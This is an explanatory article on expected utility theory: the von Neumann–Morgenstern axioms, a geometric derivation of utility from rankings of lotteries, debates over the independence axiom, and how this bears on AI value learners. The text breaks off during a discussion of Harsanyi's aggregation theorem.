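# Expected utility without utility functions, and learning values by comparing lotteries

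## Lotteries, preferences and utility functions

In decision theory, expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice among options whose results are uncertain. In its usual form, each possible outcome has a number, called its utility, and a rational person chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern foundation in the 1940s. They started with a person's preferences among risky options, although most presentations start with utilities, and proved that suitable utilities exist whenever those preferences meet a few conditions.

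### Outcomes, lotteries and mixtures

An outcome is a possible final result of a choice, described in as much detail as the chooser cares about. Suppose a traveller may get a fast train (A), a slow train (B) or no trip (C). These three outcomes are enough unless she also minds standing, in which case "slow train with a seat" and "slow train without one" are separate outcomes. Buchak, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), reports that most writers now count every fact that matters to the chooser as part of the outcome. Strictly, then, an outcome describes the whole world she ends up in, though writers usually leave out whatever the choice does not alter.

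A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes: each outcome has a probability between 0 and 1, and the probabilities add up to 1. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) uses the same definition for infinite sets of outcomes. If A is a fast train, B a slow train and C no trip, then 0.5 A + 0.3 B + 0.2 C is the lottery that gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The plus signs only separate the entries. A lottery doesn't have to be a gamble in the everyday sense. A ticket for a line that cancels one fast train in ten, and otherwise runs on time, is the lottery 0.9 A + 0.1 C. A slow train for certain is also a lottery, with probability 1 on B, so certain and risky options can be ranked together.

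If p and q are lotteries and α is a number between 0 and 1, their mixture αp + (1−α)q is a lottery that runs p with probability α and q with probability 1−α. Suppose the traveller tosses a fair coin to choose between the unreliable fast line, 0.9 A + 0.1 C, and the slow train, which gives B for certain. The toss halves each probability, so she faces 0.45 A + 0.5 B + 0.05 C. The theory treats the coin toss followed by the journey as the same object as this one-stage lottery. Steele and Stefánsson list this as a technical assumption in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). It means that if a traveller dislikes waiting for the coin to land, she has to include the waiting in her description of the outcomes, because a lottery specifies only outcomes and their probabilities.

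### The ranking

The other ingredient is a ranking of lotteries by the relation "at least as good as", written ≽. Expected utility theory takes this relation to be a total preorder. It is total if, for any lotteries p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p or both. It is a preorder if it is also transitive, so that p ≽ q and q ≽ r imply p ≽ r.

Everything else about preference comes from this one relation. The traveller strictly prefers p to q, written p ≻ q, when p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not. She is indifferent between them, written p ~ q, when both hold. In the example she strictly prefers the fast train to the slow one and the slow one to staying at home, so A ≻ B ≻ C. She is also indifferent between the slow train for certain and a lottery that gives the fast train with probability 0.8 and otherwise no trip:

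B ~ 0.8 A + 0.2 C

To be indifferent between two things is to judge them equally good, which differs from having no judgement about how they compare. A total preorder allows indifference but requires that every two options be comparable. How demanding this requirement is depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices, and since a person faced with two options must end up doing something, on that reading the requirement is met almost by definition. Steele and Stefánsson write that most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. A person may well have no judgement about how two very different things compare, such as teaching two more people to read and helping two more people to reach the age of sixty.

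### The utility function

A utility function assigns a real number u(x) to each outcome x. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability. If the traveller's outcomes have utilities u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.8 and u(C) = 0, or (1, 0.8, 0) for short, the unreliable fast line has expected utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The slow train gives B for certain, so its expected utility is 0.8, and the fast line is better despite the cancellations. The lottery 0.5 A + 0.3 B + 0.2 C has expected utility 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74, which makes it a little worse than the slow train.

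In expected utility theory, a utility function's expected values must order all the lotteries as the traveller's ranking does. The traveller is indifferent between the slow train, B, and the lottery 0.8 A + 0.2 C, so if A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, B must have utility 0.8. The assignment (1, 0.5, 0) also puts the three outcomes in the right order, but it gives the lottery an expected value of 0.8 and B a value of only 0.5. Decision theorists call an assignment that only orders the outcomes correctly an ordinal utility function.

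The figure 0.8 is the chance of the fast train at which the traveller is indifferent between the gamble and the slow train, so she did not have to find it by introspection. If she would have accepted the gamble at a chance of only 0.1, the slow train would be close to the bottom of her scale, hardly better than staying at home. Steele and Stefánsson trace this way of measuring to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed it in 1926, before von Neumann and Morgenstern.

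Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the rankings for which such numbers exist. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. A ranking ≽ of these lotteries is a total preorder that satisfies independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged) and continuity (if p is better than q and q better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other is worse) if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries p and q,

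p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x) u(x) ≥ Σ q(x) u(x),

where p(x) is the chance that p gives to outcome x and the sums run over all outcomes. This function is unique up to positive affine transformation: a second function v does the same job exactly when v = au + b for some constants a and b with a greater than 0.

Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function satisfies all the conditions. The theorem does not imply that the traveller computes anything, or that 0.8 measures an amount of satisfaction in her head. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expected value can legitimately be taken.

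We can check the uniqueness clause in the example by replacing the utilities (1, 0.8, 0) with (10, 8, 0). A lottery with chance a of the fast train and chance b of the slow one had expected utility a + 0.8b and now has 10a + 8b, ten times as much. Multiplying every expected utility by ten doesn't change which of two is larger, so both assignments order every lottery over A, B and C the same way. Adding a constant also preserves the order. Since the chances in a lottery sum to 1, adding 3 to each utility adds exactly 3 to every expected utility. Buchak compares this with converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, where multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 doesn't change which of two days is warmer.

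The theorem applies only when the lotteries' probabilities are given, as when the railway publishes reliable cancellation figures. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has weather records but must judge for herself how far they apply to the day. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem for cases like hers. In it, options assign outcomes to states of the world, and the chooser's preferences determine both her probabilities and, again up to positive affine transformation, her utilities. The relation between ranking and numbers is easier to see when the probabilities are given.

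### Value learners

In artificial intelligence, the relation between preference rankings and numerical utilities has become a design question. A value learner is a system meant to act on values that it infers from evidence rather than being given in full. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) gives the usual motivation. Coding values directly into a machine is very hard and mistakes may have serious consequences, so researchers have suggested that the machine learn its values during development, somewhat as children do. The proposal goes back to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which described agents that learn and maximise a utility function they do not know at the start. According to the *value learning* entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, Dewey's agent considers all possible utility functions and weights each by its probability. Shah's *What is ambitious value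 learning?* (2018) describes a more specific version, in which the system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. Shah adopts that model "by fiat" and notes that others tend to justify it by citing the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, AIXI (a theoretical model of an ideal agent that maximises expected reward), or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

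In reinforcement learning, the reward hypothesis of the computer scientist Richard Sutton is that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal, the reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this among the field's dogmas, partly because a reward function cannot express a goal with incomparable options. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues asked which goals satisfy the hypothesis. Without assuming a reward, they define a goal as a preference relation on probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. If the relation satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a utility function over histories exists, and the reward for each step can be defined as the change in utility that the step brings. This reward may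 depend on everything that has happened so far. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, as reinforcement learning usually assumes, they need a fifth condition, on how delay affects preferences. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in a similar way to trajectories, the courses of events that a system may produce. So even when designers describe goals as rewards from the start, the usual argument for doing so begins with a ranking of lotteries.

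### Two questions

Can one state expected utility theory, and use it, with no utility function at all? Nothing in the theorem's conditions mentions one. But people do say things that sound irreducibly numerical, for example that the step from the slow train to the fast one is worth a quarter of the step from no trip to the slow train. Bowling and colleagues show how to put such claims in terms of the ranking alone. Suppose A is better than B by α times as much as C is better than D, for any four lotteries. In utilities, u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D)). Collect the positive terms on each side, divide by 1 + α, and the equation becomes an indifference between two mixtures:

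1/(1+α) A + α/(1+α) D ~ 1/(1+α) B + α/(1+α) C

For the traveller, α is 1/4, B and C are both the slow train, and D is no trip. The left side is then the fast train with probability 0.8 and otherwise no trip, and the right side is the slow train for certain. Her claim about the sizes of the two steps is therefore equivalent to her original indifference between these two options.

Philosophers disagree about how much this formal equivalence matters. Some, whom Buchak calls psychological realists, hold that utility corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire. If so, a theory without utility may omit what explains the preferences. Formalists regard the function as a convenient way to represent preferences and would presumably miss it only when calculating. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) notes that standard decision theory takes preference as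 basic and constructs utility from it, but defends a version of the reverse order, which starts from utilities and probabilities. The equivalence does not settle the disagreement, but it makes it reasonable to ask, for any particular use of the theory, whether the utility function does anything that the preference ranking could not.

The second question is whether designers can specify a value learner by saying which of two outcome distributions is better, if the numbers are partly arbitrary. An outcome distribution is a lottery that an action or policy produces. Two learners that had inferred (1, 0.8, 0) and (10, 8, 0) from the traveller's behaviour would always book the same ticket, and it would make no sense to ask which had found her true utilities. A designer could then drop the numbers and ask only for the comparisons. Dewey's proposal is a reason to hesitate, because his agent weighs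 many candidate utility functions at once, and multiplying one of them by ten can change which ticket has the highest weighted sum.

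## Expected utility stated as a ranking of lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes four axioms, each of which constrains only the ranking ≽. A traveller can use these axioms and a few simple judgements to work out how complicated lotteries compare, without first assigning any utilities.

### The four axioms

Completeness and transitivity are the two conditions that make ≽ a total preorder. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a slow train for certain and a gamble that gives her either the fast train or no trip. If the gamble's chance of the fast train is above 0.9, she takes it, and if it is below 0.7, she takes the slow train. Between 0.7 and 0.9, she neither prefers one option nor considers them equally good, which completeness rules out.

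Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring the fast train to the slow one, the slow one to no trip, and no trip to the fast train. It also rules out ignoring small differences that add up to one that matters. A traveller might not notice the difference between a 0.80 and a 0.81 chance of the fast train, or between 0.81 and 0.82, and so on up to 0.90, and so might treat each neighbouring pair as equally good. Transitivity then implies that the 0.80 chance is at least as good as the 0.90 chance, which she doesn't believe.

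The other two axioms are about mixtures. Independence holds if, for all lotteries p, q and r and every α above 0 and up to 1,

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r.

The traveller is indifferent between the slow train (B) and a gamble that gives her a 0.8 chance of the fast train (A) and a 0.2 chance of no trip (C). She then learns that there is a 0.5 chance that a strike will stop all trains tomorrow. The slow ticket is now 0.5 B + 0.5 C, and the gamble is 0.4 A + 0.6 C. Independence requires her to be indifferent between these too. If she now prefers the gamble because the slow train is no longer certain, she violates the axiom, as many people do in experiments.

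Continuity holds if, whenever p ≻ q ≻ r, there are numbers α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that

αp + (1−α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1−β)r.

Let r be a fatal crash. The traveller prefers the fast train to the slow one and the slow one to the crash, so continuity requires her to accept some chance of a crash, perhaps one in a billion, to get the fast train instead of the slow one. If she would accept no such chance, however small, she violates continuity. Anyone who drives an extra mile to save ten dollars makes this kind of trade, though the axiom sounds harsh when applied to a fatal crash.

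### Comparing two lotteries without utilities

Consider two lotteries over the fast train, the slow train and no trip:

p = 0.5 A + 0.2 B + 0.3 C
q = 0.3 A + 0.5 B + 0.2 C

Lottery q gives the traveller a smaller chance of the fast train but also a smaller chance of staying at home. Her indifference between B and 0.8 A + 0.2 C is enough to determine which lottery is better.

We can write p as a mixture that gives the slow train with probability 0.2 and everything else with probability 0.8:

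p = 0.2 B + 0.8 (0.625 A + 0.375 C)

By independence, replacing B in this mixture with something equally good produces a lottery equally good as p. The replacement is 0.8 A + 0.2 C, so the 0.2 chance of the slow train turns into an extra 0.16 chance of the fast train and an extra 0.04 chance of no trip. In q, the 0.5 chance of the slow train turns into 0.40 and 0.10. This gives

p ~ 0.66 A + 0.34 C
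q ~ 0.70 A + 0.30 C

The lottery with the 0.70 chance of the fast train is better, also by independence. The two lotteries on the right share a 0.66 chance of A and a 0.30 chance of C. They differ only in the remaining 0.04, which is a chance of the fast train in one and of no trip in the other. The traveller prefers the fast train to no trip, and by independence the shared 0.96 can't reverse that preference. By transitivity, q ≻ p.

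The method works for any number of outcomes. For each outcome, the chooser needs a threshold probability, at which that outcome is as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst outcome otherwise. She can then turn every lottery into an equally good one between the best and worst outcomes, and pick the lottery whose equivalent has the highest chance of the best outcome.

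Continuity guarantees that every outcome has a threshold. If we order the gambles between the fast train and no trip by their chance of the fast train, those worse than the slow train lie at the lower end and those better than it lie at the upper end, because a higher chance is always better. If the gamble where the two groups meet were better than the slow train, then by continuity it would still be better with a slightly higher chance of no trip, so the better group would extend below the meeting point. If it were worse, the worse group would extend above that point by the same reasoning. Since neither is possible, completeness implies that this gamble ties with the slow train.

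The numbers 0.66 and 0.70 are chances of catching a fast train, so nobody had to choose a scale for them. They equal the expected utilities if the utilities are (1, 0.8, 0). With utilities (10, 8, 0), the expected utilities would be 6.6 and 7, but the chances would still be 0.66 and 0.70.

### The ranking as a half-plane

The same facts have a geometric form, which makes it easier to see where utility functions come from. The lotteries over A, B and C fill a triangle with the three outcomes at its corners. Moving from p to q in the triangle means following the arrow

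q − p = (−0.2, 0.3, −0.1).

The entries of such an arrow always sum to zero, because any probability that one outcome loses, another gains.

Independence makes the order of two lotteries depend only on the arrow between them and not on where the arrow starts. Suppose that q − p = q′ − p′. Then q + p′ = q′ + p, so the even mixtures ½q + ½p′ and ½q′ + ½p are the same lottery. Now apply independence twice, mixing the first pair with p′ and the second pair with p:

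q ≽ p if and only if ½q + ½p′ ≽ ½p + ½p′
q′ ≽ p′ if and only if ½q′ + ½p ≽ ½p′ + ½p

The two comparisons on the right are the same, so q ≽ p holds exactly when q′ ≽ p′ does. For instance, the arrow from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) is again (−0.2, 0.3, −0.1), and since q is better than p, the second lottery is better than the first here too. The arrow's length doesn't matter either, because a lottery part of the way from p to q is a mixture of the two, and by independence it is at least as good as p exactly when q is.

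Belavkin (2014), in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, starts from these two properties. He extends the ranking from lotteries to a whole vector space and assumes that the order of two vectors stays the same when both are multiplied by the same positive number or have the same vector added to them. He notes that independence is the form these two assumptions take when the vectors must be probability distributions.

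An arrow is improving if it leads to a lottery at least as good as the one it starts from. An improving arrow stays improving if we lengthen or shorten it, and the sum of two improving arrows d and e is also improving. To show this for the sum, we start from a lottery s in the middle of the triangle and shrink d and e until both fit inside. Then s + d ≽ s and s + d + e ≽ s + d, so s + d + e ≽ s by transitivity. A set of arrows with these two properties is a convex cone, which in the plane looks like a slice of pie that extends forever.

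By completeness, for every arrow, either it or its reverse is improving, so the slice covers at least 180 degrees. If it covers more, sums of its arrows fill the rest of the plane, so every arrow is improving and all lotteries tie. Otherwise, it covers exactly half the plane.

The remaining arrows run along the edge of the half-plane. By completeness, at least one of the two opposite edge directions is improving. Continuity makes both improving, so lotteries on a line parallel to the edge are equally good. Suppose instead that e runs along the edge and is improving but its reverse is not. Then s + e is strictly better than s. Let d be an arrow inside the half-plane, so that s − d is strictly worse than s. By continuity, some mixture of s + e and s − d, with a positive chance of the latter, is better than s. But the arrow from s to such a mixture is αe − (1−α)d, which points outside the half-plane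 whenever α is below 1, so the mixture cannot be better than s. Continuity fails for a traveller who cares first about the chance of arriving at all and uses speed only to break ties, because only one of the two edge directions is improving.

Under all four axioms, the improving arrows therefore form either the entire plane or a closed half-plane, which includes its whole edge. For the traveller, the edge runs along the arrow from B to 0.8 A + 0.2 C, which is (0.8, −1, 0.2). Her indifference lines are all parallel to this edge.

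A utility function is a vector perpendicular to this edge that points towards the improving side. The vector u = (1, 0.8, 0) qualifies, because its product with the edge is 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0. Its product with q − p is −0.2 + 0.24 − 0 = 0.04, which is the difference between the expected utilities of q (0.70) and p (0.66). This is positive, so the move from p to q is an improvement. In general, q ≽ p exactly when the product of u with q − p is zero or more, that is, when q has at least as high an expected utility as p.

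Every half-plane has a perpendicular vector, so the four axioms are enough to guarantee a utility function. If all lotteries tie, a function that gives every outcome the same number represents the ranking. A positive affine transformation rescales the vector and adds the same number to all its entries, which doesn't change which arrows have a positive product with it.

With n outcomes, the triangle becomes a figure with n − 1 dimensions and the edge becomes a hyperplane, but the steps of the argument are the same. For general vector spaces, Belavkin replaces continuity with the Archimedean axiom. Under this axiom, if no number of copies of x adds up to something better than y, then x is no better than zero. He proves that a totally preordered vector space satisfies his three conditions if and only if a linear function, closed in a technical sense, represents it. On probability distributions,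 that function is expected utility. The proof takes about half a page, and Belavkin remarks that a direct proof takes five pages in a textbook.

### The original axioms and Herstein and Milnor's version

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) states its axioms for abstract objects u, v, w, rather than for lotteries and a preference relation. It calls these objects utilities, although they aren't numbers. Any two objects u and v have a combination αu + (1−α)v for every α between 0 and 1. Exactly one of u > v, u = v and u < v holds for each pair, and > is transitive. If u > v, then every combination of the two lies strictly between them. If u > w > v, then some combination of u and v lies above w and another lies below it. Combining also obeys ordinary algebra, so a β chance of u inside an α chance amounts to an αβ chance of u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern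 prove that we can assign these objects numbers that preserve both the order and the combinations.

This list doesn't state independence explicitly, but the economist Edmond Malinvaud explained in 1952 that the equals sign implies it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treat two equally good things as one object. The slow train and the 0.8 chance of the fast train would be the same "utility", so swapping one for the other inside a combination changes nothing, and the substitution step in the calculation above needs no justification. If we treat equally good lotteries as distinct, as most later authors do, we have to assume explicitly that such a swap makes no difference.

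In 1953 the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor separated the theorem from probability altogether. They considered any set with a mixing operation that satisfies three rules. Mixing a with b in proportions 1 and 0 gives a, the order in which one names the two ingredients is irrelevant, and repeated mixing multiplies the proportions. On such a mixture set they assumed a total preorder, a form of continuity, and an independence condition that covers only ties and even mixtures:

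if a ~ b, then ½a + ½c ~ ½b + ½c.

Their continuity condition applies when a sequence of proportions α approaches a limit. If the mixture αa + (1−α)b is at least as good as c at every proportion in the sequence, it must also be at least as good as c at the limit, and the same goes for "at most as good as". The axioms all hold if and only if some function represents the ranking and gives a mixture the weighted average of its ingredients' values. Given the other axioms, the condition on even mixtures is as strong as full independence.

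Lotteries are one example of a mixture set, and what the theorem implies depends on the mixing operation. Suppose one lottery pays £0 or £100 with equal chances and another pays £40 for certain. Mixing their probabilities evenly gives a half chance of £40 and a quarter chance each of £0 and £100. Mixing their amounts evenly, rank by rank, gives equal chances of £20 and £70. The economist Menahem Yaari used this second operation in 1987. A ranking that satisfies the axioms for it is linear in money and can be nonlinear in probabilities, the reverse of expected utility. Expected utility theory therefore depends on its independence axiom being about mixtures of probabilities.

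### Machine-checked proofs

Researchers have also checked the theorem with proof assistants, programs that verify every step of a proof. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) used Isabelle in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*. Parsert's proof file, *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, starts from independence as a condition on lotteries and derives from it, among other things, that a better lottery beats any proper mixture of itself with a worse one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed this as an axiom, and the lemma is named after that axiom.

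Li (2025) reports in *From Axioms to Algorithms* that the proof assistant Lean 4 verified proofs that a utility function exists and is unique up to positive affine transformation. Li also claims "greater precision at decision boundaries" than classical presentations, but the paper's continuity axiom, as printed in both words and code, is too strong at one such boundary. Whenever p ≽ q, q ≽ r and p ≻ r, the axiom requires one mixture of p and r that is strictly better than q and another that is strictly worse.

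The problem arises when q is the same lottery as p. Let both be the fast train for certain, and let r be no trip. The conditions hold, so the axiom requires some gamble between the fast train and no trip to be better than the fast train for certain. But independence implies that every such gamble is worse. The same contradiction arises for any p and r with p ≻ r, so only the ranking on which all lotteries tie satisfies all the printed axioms. A proof assistant doesn't detect this kind of mistake, because it checks only whether the conclusions follow from the axioms. Li verifies that rankings by expected utility satisfy independence, but the same check on the continuity axiom would have failed.

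Two placeholders in the paper's sample code happen to fit this trivial ranking. The example preference procedure always returns "yes" when checking whether one lottery is at least as good as another, and the function that should construct utilities returns 0 for every outcome.

The correct strict form requires p ≻ q ≻ r, as in the axiom above. Parsert uses another correct form, which has the weak premises p ≽ q ≽ r but requires only that some mixture of p and r be exactly as good as q, with α from 0 to 1 inclusive. If q is p, then α = 1 works. Li's version combines Parsert's weak premises with the strict form's conclusion. Using either correct form repairs the axiom, and the classical theorem still holds.

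### Why accept independence?

Of the four axioms, independence does the most to determine the form of the ranking and has attracted the most criticism. The usual defence starts from the fact that only one part of a mixture can occur. If the strike goes ahead, the traveller stays at home whichever ticket she bought. If it doesn't, she has either the slow train or the gamble, just as she would if no strike had been threatened. Her choice matters only if there is no strike, so she should choose as she would if she knew there would be none. Butter may be worth more to someone who also has bread because she can consume them together, but a lottery gives her only one of its outcomes.

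The independence axiom allows a person to be cautious, although an example from Belavkin seems to show otherwise. Four outcomes have utilities of −$1,000, −$1, $1 and $1,000. One lottery gives an even chance of the two middle outcomes, and another gives an even chance of the two extremes. Both have an expected utility of zero, but a cautious person would prefer the smaller stakes. If we start from her ranking of the lotteries, the four axioms allow this preference, and it shows that the dollar amounts are not her utilities.

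A problem that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 is harder to answer. In one version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets and faces two separate choices between prizes:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| First choice, risky | nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
| Second choice, safe | €1 million | €1 million | nothing |
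| Second choice, risky | nothing | €5 million | nothing |

Within each choice, the two options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and the two choices are identical on the first eleven tickets. By independence, anyone who takes the safe option in one choice should take it in the other. Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay, defends them by arguing that a sure million provides a floor, and that giving it up for a 1 per cent chance of nothing is a real loss, while the second choice has no floor to give up.

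The essay adds that a person with a large safety net can take more risk on the rest. This is true of savings, which she has whichever ticket she draws. But the million on tickets 12 to 100 doesn't help her if she draws ticket 1. So the defence has to rest on the value of certainty itself, which is a feature of the whole lottery and not of any single outcome. The underlying disagreement between the two sides is whether a rational person may care about such features.

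Defenders of independence often answer that outcomes can include whatever a person cares about. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million may feel worse to her than getting nothing when she expected nothing. If so, these are different outcomes, and the usual pattern of choices violates no axiom. The same answer applies to a parent who has two children and one concert ticket. She is indifferent about which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. Independence implies that the coin toss is no better than giving either child the ticket for certain, unless "the younger child gets it after a fair toss" is an outcome of its own. There is some evidence for treating it as one. Suppose a moody grandfather offers to decide, and the parent thinks he is equally likely to pick either child. If she still prefers the coin, she can't be responding to the probabilities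 alone, because they are the same. But anyone who may redescribe outcomes without limit can make almost any behaviour consistent with independence, and the axiom then rules out very little.

### Changing plans halfway

Another argument for independence concerns choices made over time. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, the economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that independence follows from two conditions. The first, dynamic consistency, is that one carries out the plan one has made. The second, which Hammond calls consequentialism, is that a choice should depend only on what is still possible when one makes it.

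Suppose another traveller is especially fond of certainty. She prefers the slow train to a gamble with a 0.85 chance of the fast train. But when a strike may stop all trains with probability 0.5, she prefers the gamble, which gives 0.425 A + 0.575 C, to the slow ticket, which gives 0.5 B + 0.5 C. She starts with a slow ticket and pays a euro to exchange it for the gamble before the unions decide whether to strike. If they call off the strike, she again prefers the slow train and pays another euro to change back, which leaves her with her original ticket and two euros poorer. If the strike goes ahead, she stays at home, one euro poorer. In either case she would have done better to keep her original ticket.

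*On The Independence Axiom* replies that Hammond's conditions are sufficient for independence but that people can avoid such losses without satisfying both, and it describes two ways to do so. Under the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990), the traveller chooses the best overall plan before the strike decision and sticks to it. She exchanges her ticket once and keeps the gamble, although she would now rather have the slow train. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would change back and lose two euros for nothing, so she refuses the exchange. She loses no money, but she ends up with a plan she ranks below the one she gave up.

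This refutes the simple claim that anyone who violates independence can be drained of money, but both ways of avoiding that loss have a drawback. Once the unions have called off the strike, a resolute traveller chooses differently from someone with the same tastes, tickets and trains who never heard of a strike. The essay compares her to a person who keeps a commitment after it has become a burden. Usually something that still exists, such as a promise or a reputation, explains why that person keeps it, but the traveller's choice is explained only by the possibility of a strike that didn't happen.

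Some critics reject exploitation arguments outright. In the comments on Armstrong's *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, one reader pointed out that people who face Allais's problem choose once and nobody offers them any trades. This reader argued that preferring one gamble to another doesn't commit a person to swapping them on demand forever. Another reader answered that the exploiter needs only one copy of each gamble, passes them back and forth, and never has to pay out, so the victim is in the same position before every trade and has no reason to choose differently. The disagreement is about whether a person's preferences are irrational if they would lead to a loss in trades that she will never face.

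### Theories that weaken independence

*On The Independence Axiom* also argues that the axiom must be too strong, because so many researchers have proposed theories that relax it. In the rank-dependent utility theory that the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, independence holds only among gambles that put the outcomes in the same order, and the chooser may give extra weight to the worst or best results. Other theories keep only betweenness, the condition that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either. In the triangle, this keeps indifference lines straight but allows them to fan out, so an arrow can be an improvement in one place and not in another. But several of the theories that relax independence, including the best-known, cumulative prospect theory, are attempts to describe how people actually choose. Their agreement is evidence that people violate independence,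 which the axiom's defenders already accept.

The essay's preferred alternative is ergodicity economics, the programme of the physicist Ole Peters, in which a person maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth. This amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth if each bet multiplies her wealth by a random factor, and expected wealth if bets add or subtract fixed amounts. The essay describes this dependence on circumstances as a violation of independence. But as long as the kind of bet stays the same, she ranks lotteries by the expected value of one function and so satisfies the axiom. When the kind of bet changes, the same sum of money leads to different future prospects, so one could count it as a different outcome.

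Armstrong takes a middle position. He considers independence the most controversial axiom and the other three very solid, and he asks how much of expected utility still holds without independence. He replaces it with two weaker conditions. The first is that a lottery with a positive average μ is better than a certain return slightly below μ if its results cluster closely enough around μ. More exactly, for every ε above 0 there is a δ above 0 such that any lottery with average μ and standard deviation below δμ is better than (1−ε)μ for certain. The second is that no lottery with a positive average is better than receiving that average for certain, which excludes a love of risk for its own sake.

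Suppose a person will receive n independent offers, each with the same average β above 0 and a standard deviation below some limit K. If she accepts them all, her total has an average of nβ and a standard deviation below K√n, which grows more slowly than the average. With β = 1 and K = 10, the standard deviation is at most 10 per cent of the average for ten thousand offers and 1 per cent for a million. For any small fraction ε and large enough n, accepting every offer is therefore better than receiving (1−ε)nβ for certain. If she refused more than a fraction ε of the offers, her average would fall below (1−ε)nβ, which is worse than receiving that amount for certain because she doesn't love risk. She must therefore accept nearly all of them, so, as Armstrong argues, aggregating the offers makes her behave much like someone who maximises expected utility.

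The argument covers people who face many separate risks of limited size. It gives no reason to follow expected utility in a single decision that outweighs all the others, which is where critics of the independence axiom most want to depart from expected utility. Armstrong also has to assume a utility function from the beginning, as he acknowledges, in order to define the average and spread of a lottery. Under the four axioms, which include independence, the traveller's comparisons of lotteries are enough to produce a utility function.

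## What the ranking leaves open about utility

Many utility functions fit the traveller's ranking. How many depends on whether the numbers must rank lotteries as well as outcomes, and on whether a lottery's score must be an average of its outcomes' numbers.

### How far a ranking fixes the numbers

If the numbers only have to rank the fast train (A), the slow train (B) and no trip (C), (100, 0, −8) works as well as (1, 0.8, 0), and so does any increasing function of either. The textbook chapter *Preference* recounts how ordinalists such as the economist Vilfredo Pareto thought choices could reveal only the order of the outcomes. Someone who picks tea over coffee shows that she prefers tea, but not that she likes it twice as much. If the ordinalists had been right, "maximise expected utility" would have been useless advice. Suppose the traveller can swap the slow train for a 0.6 chance of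 the fast train and a 0.4 chance of no trip. She should refuse if the utilities are (1, 0.8, 0) and accept if they are (1, 0.5, 0), but there would be no reason to choose one assignment over the other.

Her choices among lotteries remove most of this freedom. If expected utilities must also match her indifference between B and 0.8 A + 0.2 C, we can choose only the zero and the unit of the scale, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Preference* contrasts such scales with length, which has a natural zero. If an arm is four times as long as a pencil in inches, it is also four times as long in centimetres. But a day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as warm as a day at 10, because in Fahrenheit those days are at 68 and 50 degrees.

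All this assumes that a lottery's score is the average of its outcomes' numbers. Suppose we start from (1, 0.8, 0) and square every expected utility. The slow train and 0.8 A + 0.2 C now both score 0.64, so the traveller is still indifferent between them. The two lotteries that scored 0.66 and 0.70 in the last section now score about 0.44 and 0.49, so the better one still scores higher. We can calculate a lottery's new score from the outcomes' new scores, (1, 0.64, 0), by taking their square roots, averaging them and squaring the result. This rule is clumsy, but it orders every lottery exactly as the traveller does, and any other increasing function could replace the square. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) point out in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are only about order, so they don't by themselves favour averages over rules like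 this one.

Suppose two people disagree about how good the slow train is for the traveller. On a scale where no trip is 0 and the fast train is 1, one person puts the slow train at 0.8 and the other puts it at 0.64. We can't tell from the traveller's ranking of lotteries which of them is right.

### Does Harsanyi's sum add up well-being?

This gap matters most in an argument about ethics. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that he took to justify utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. According to Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, Harsanyi assumes that each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected utility axioms, as does society's. Harsanyi also assumes a Pareto condition, which requires society to prefer one lottery to another if everyone does. It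 follows that society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

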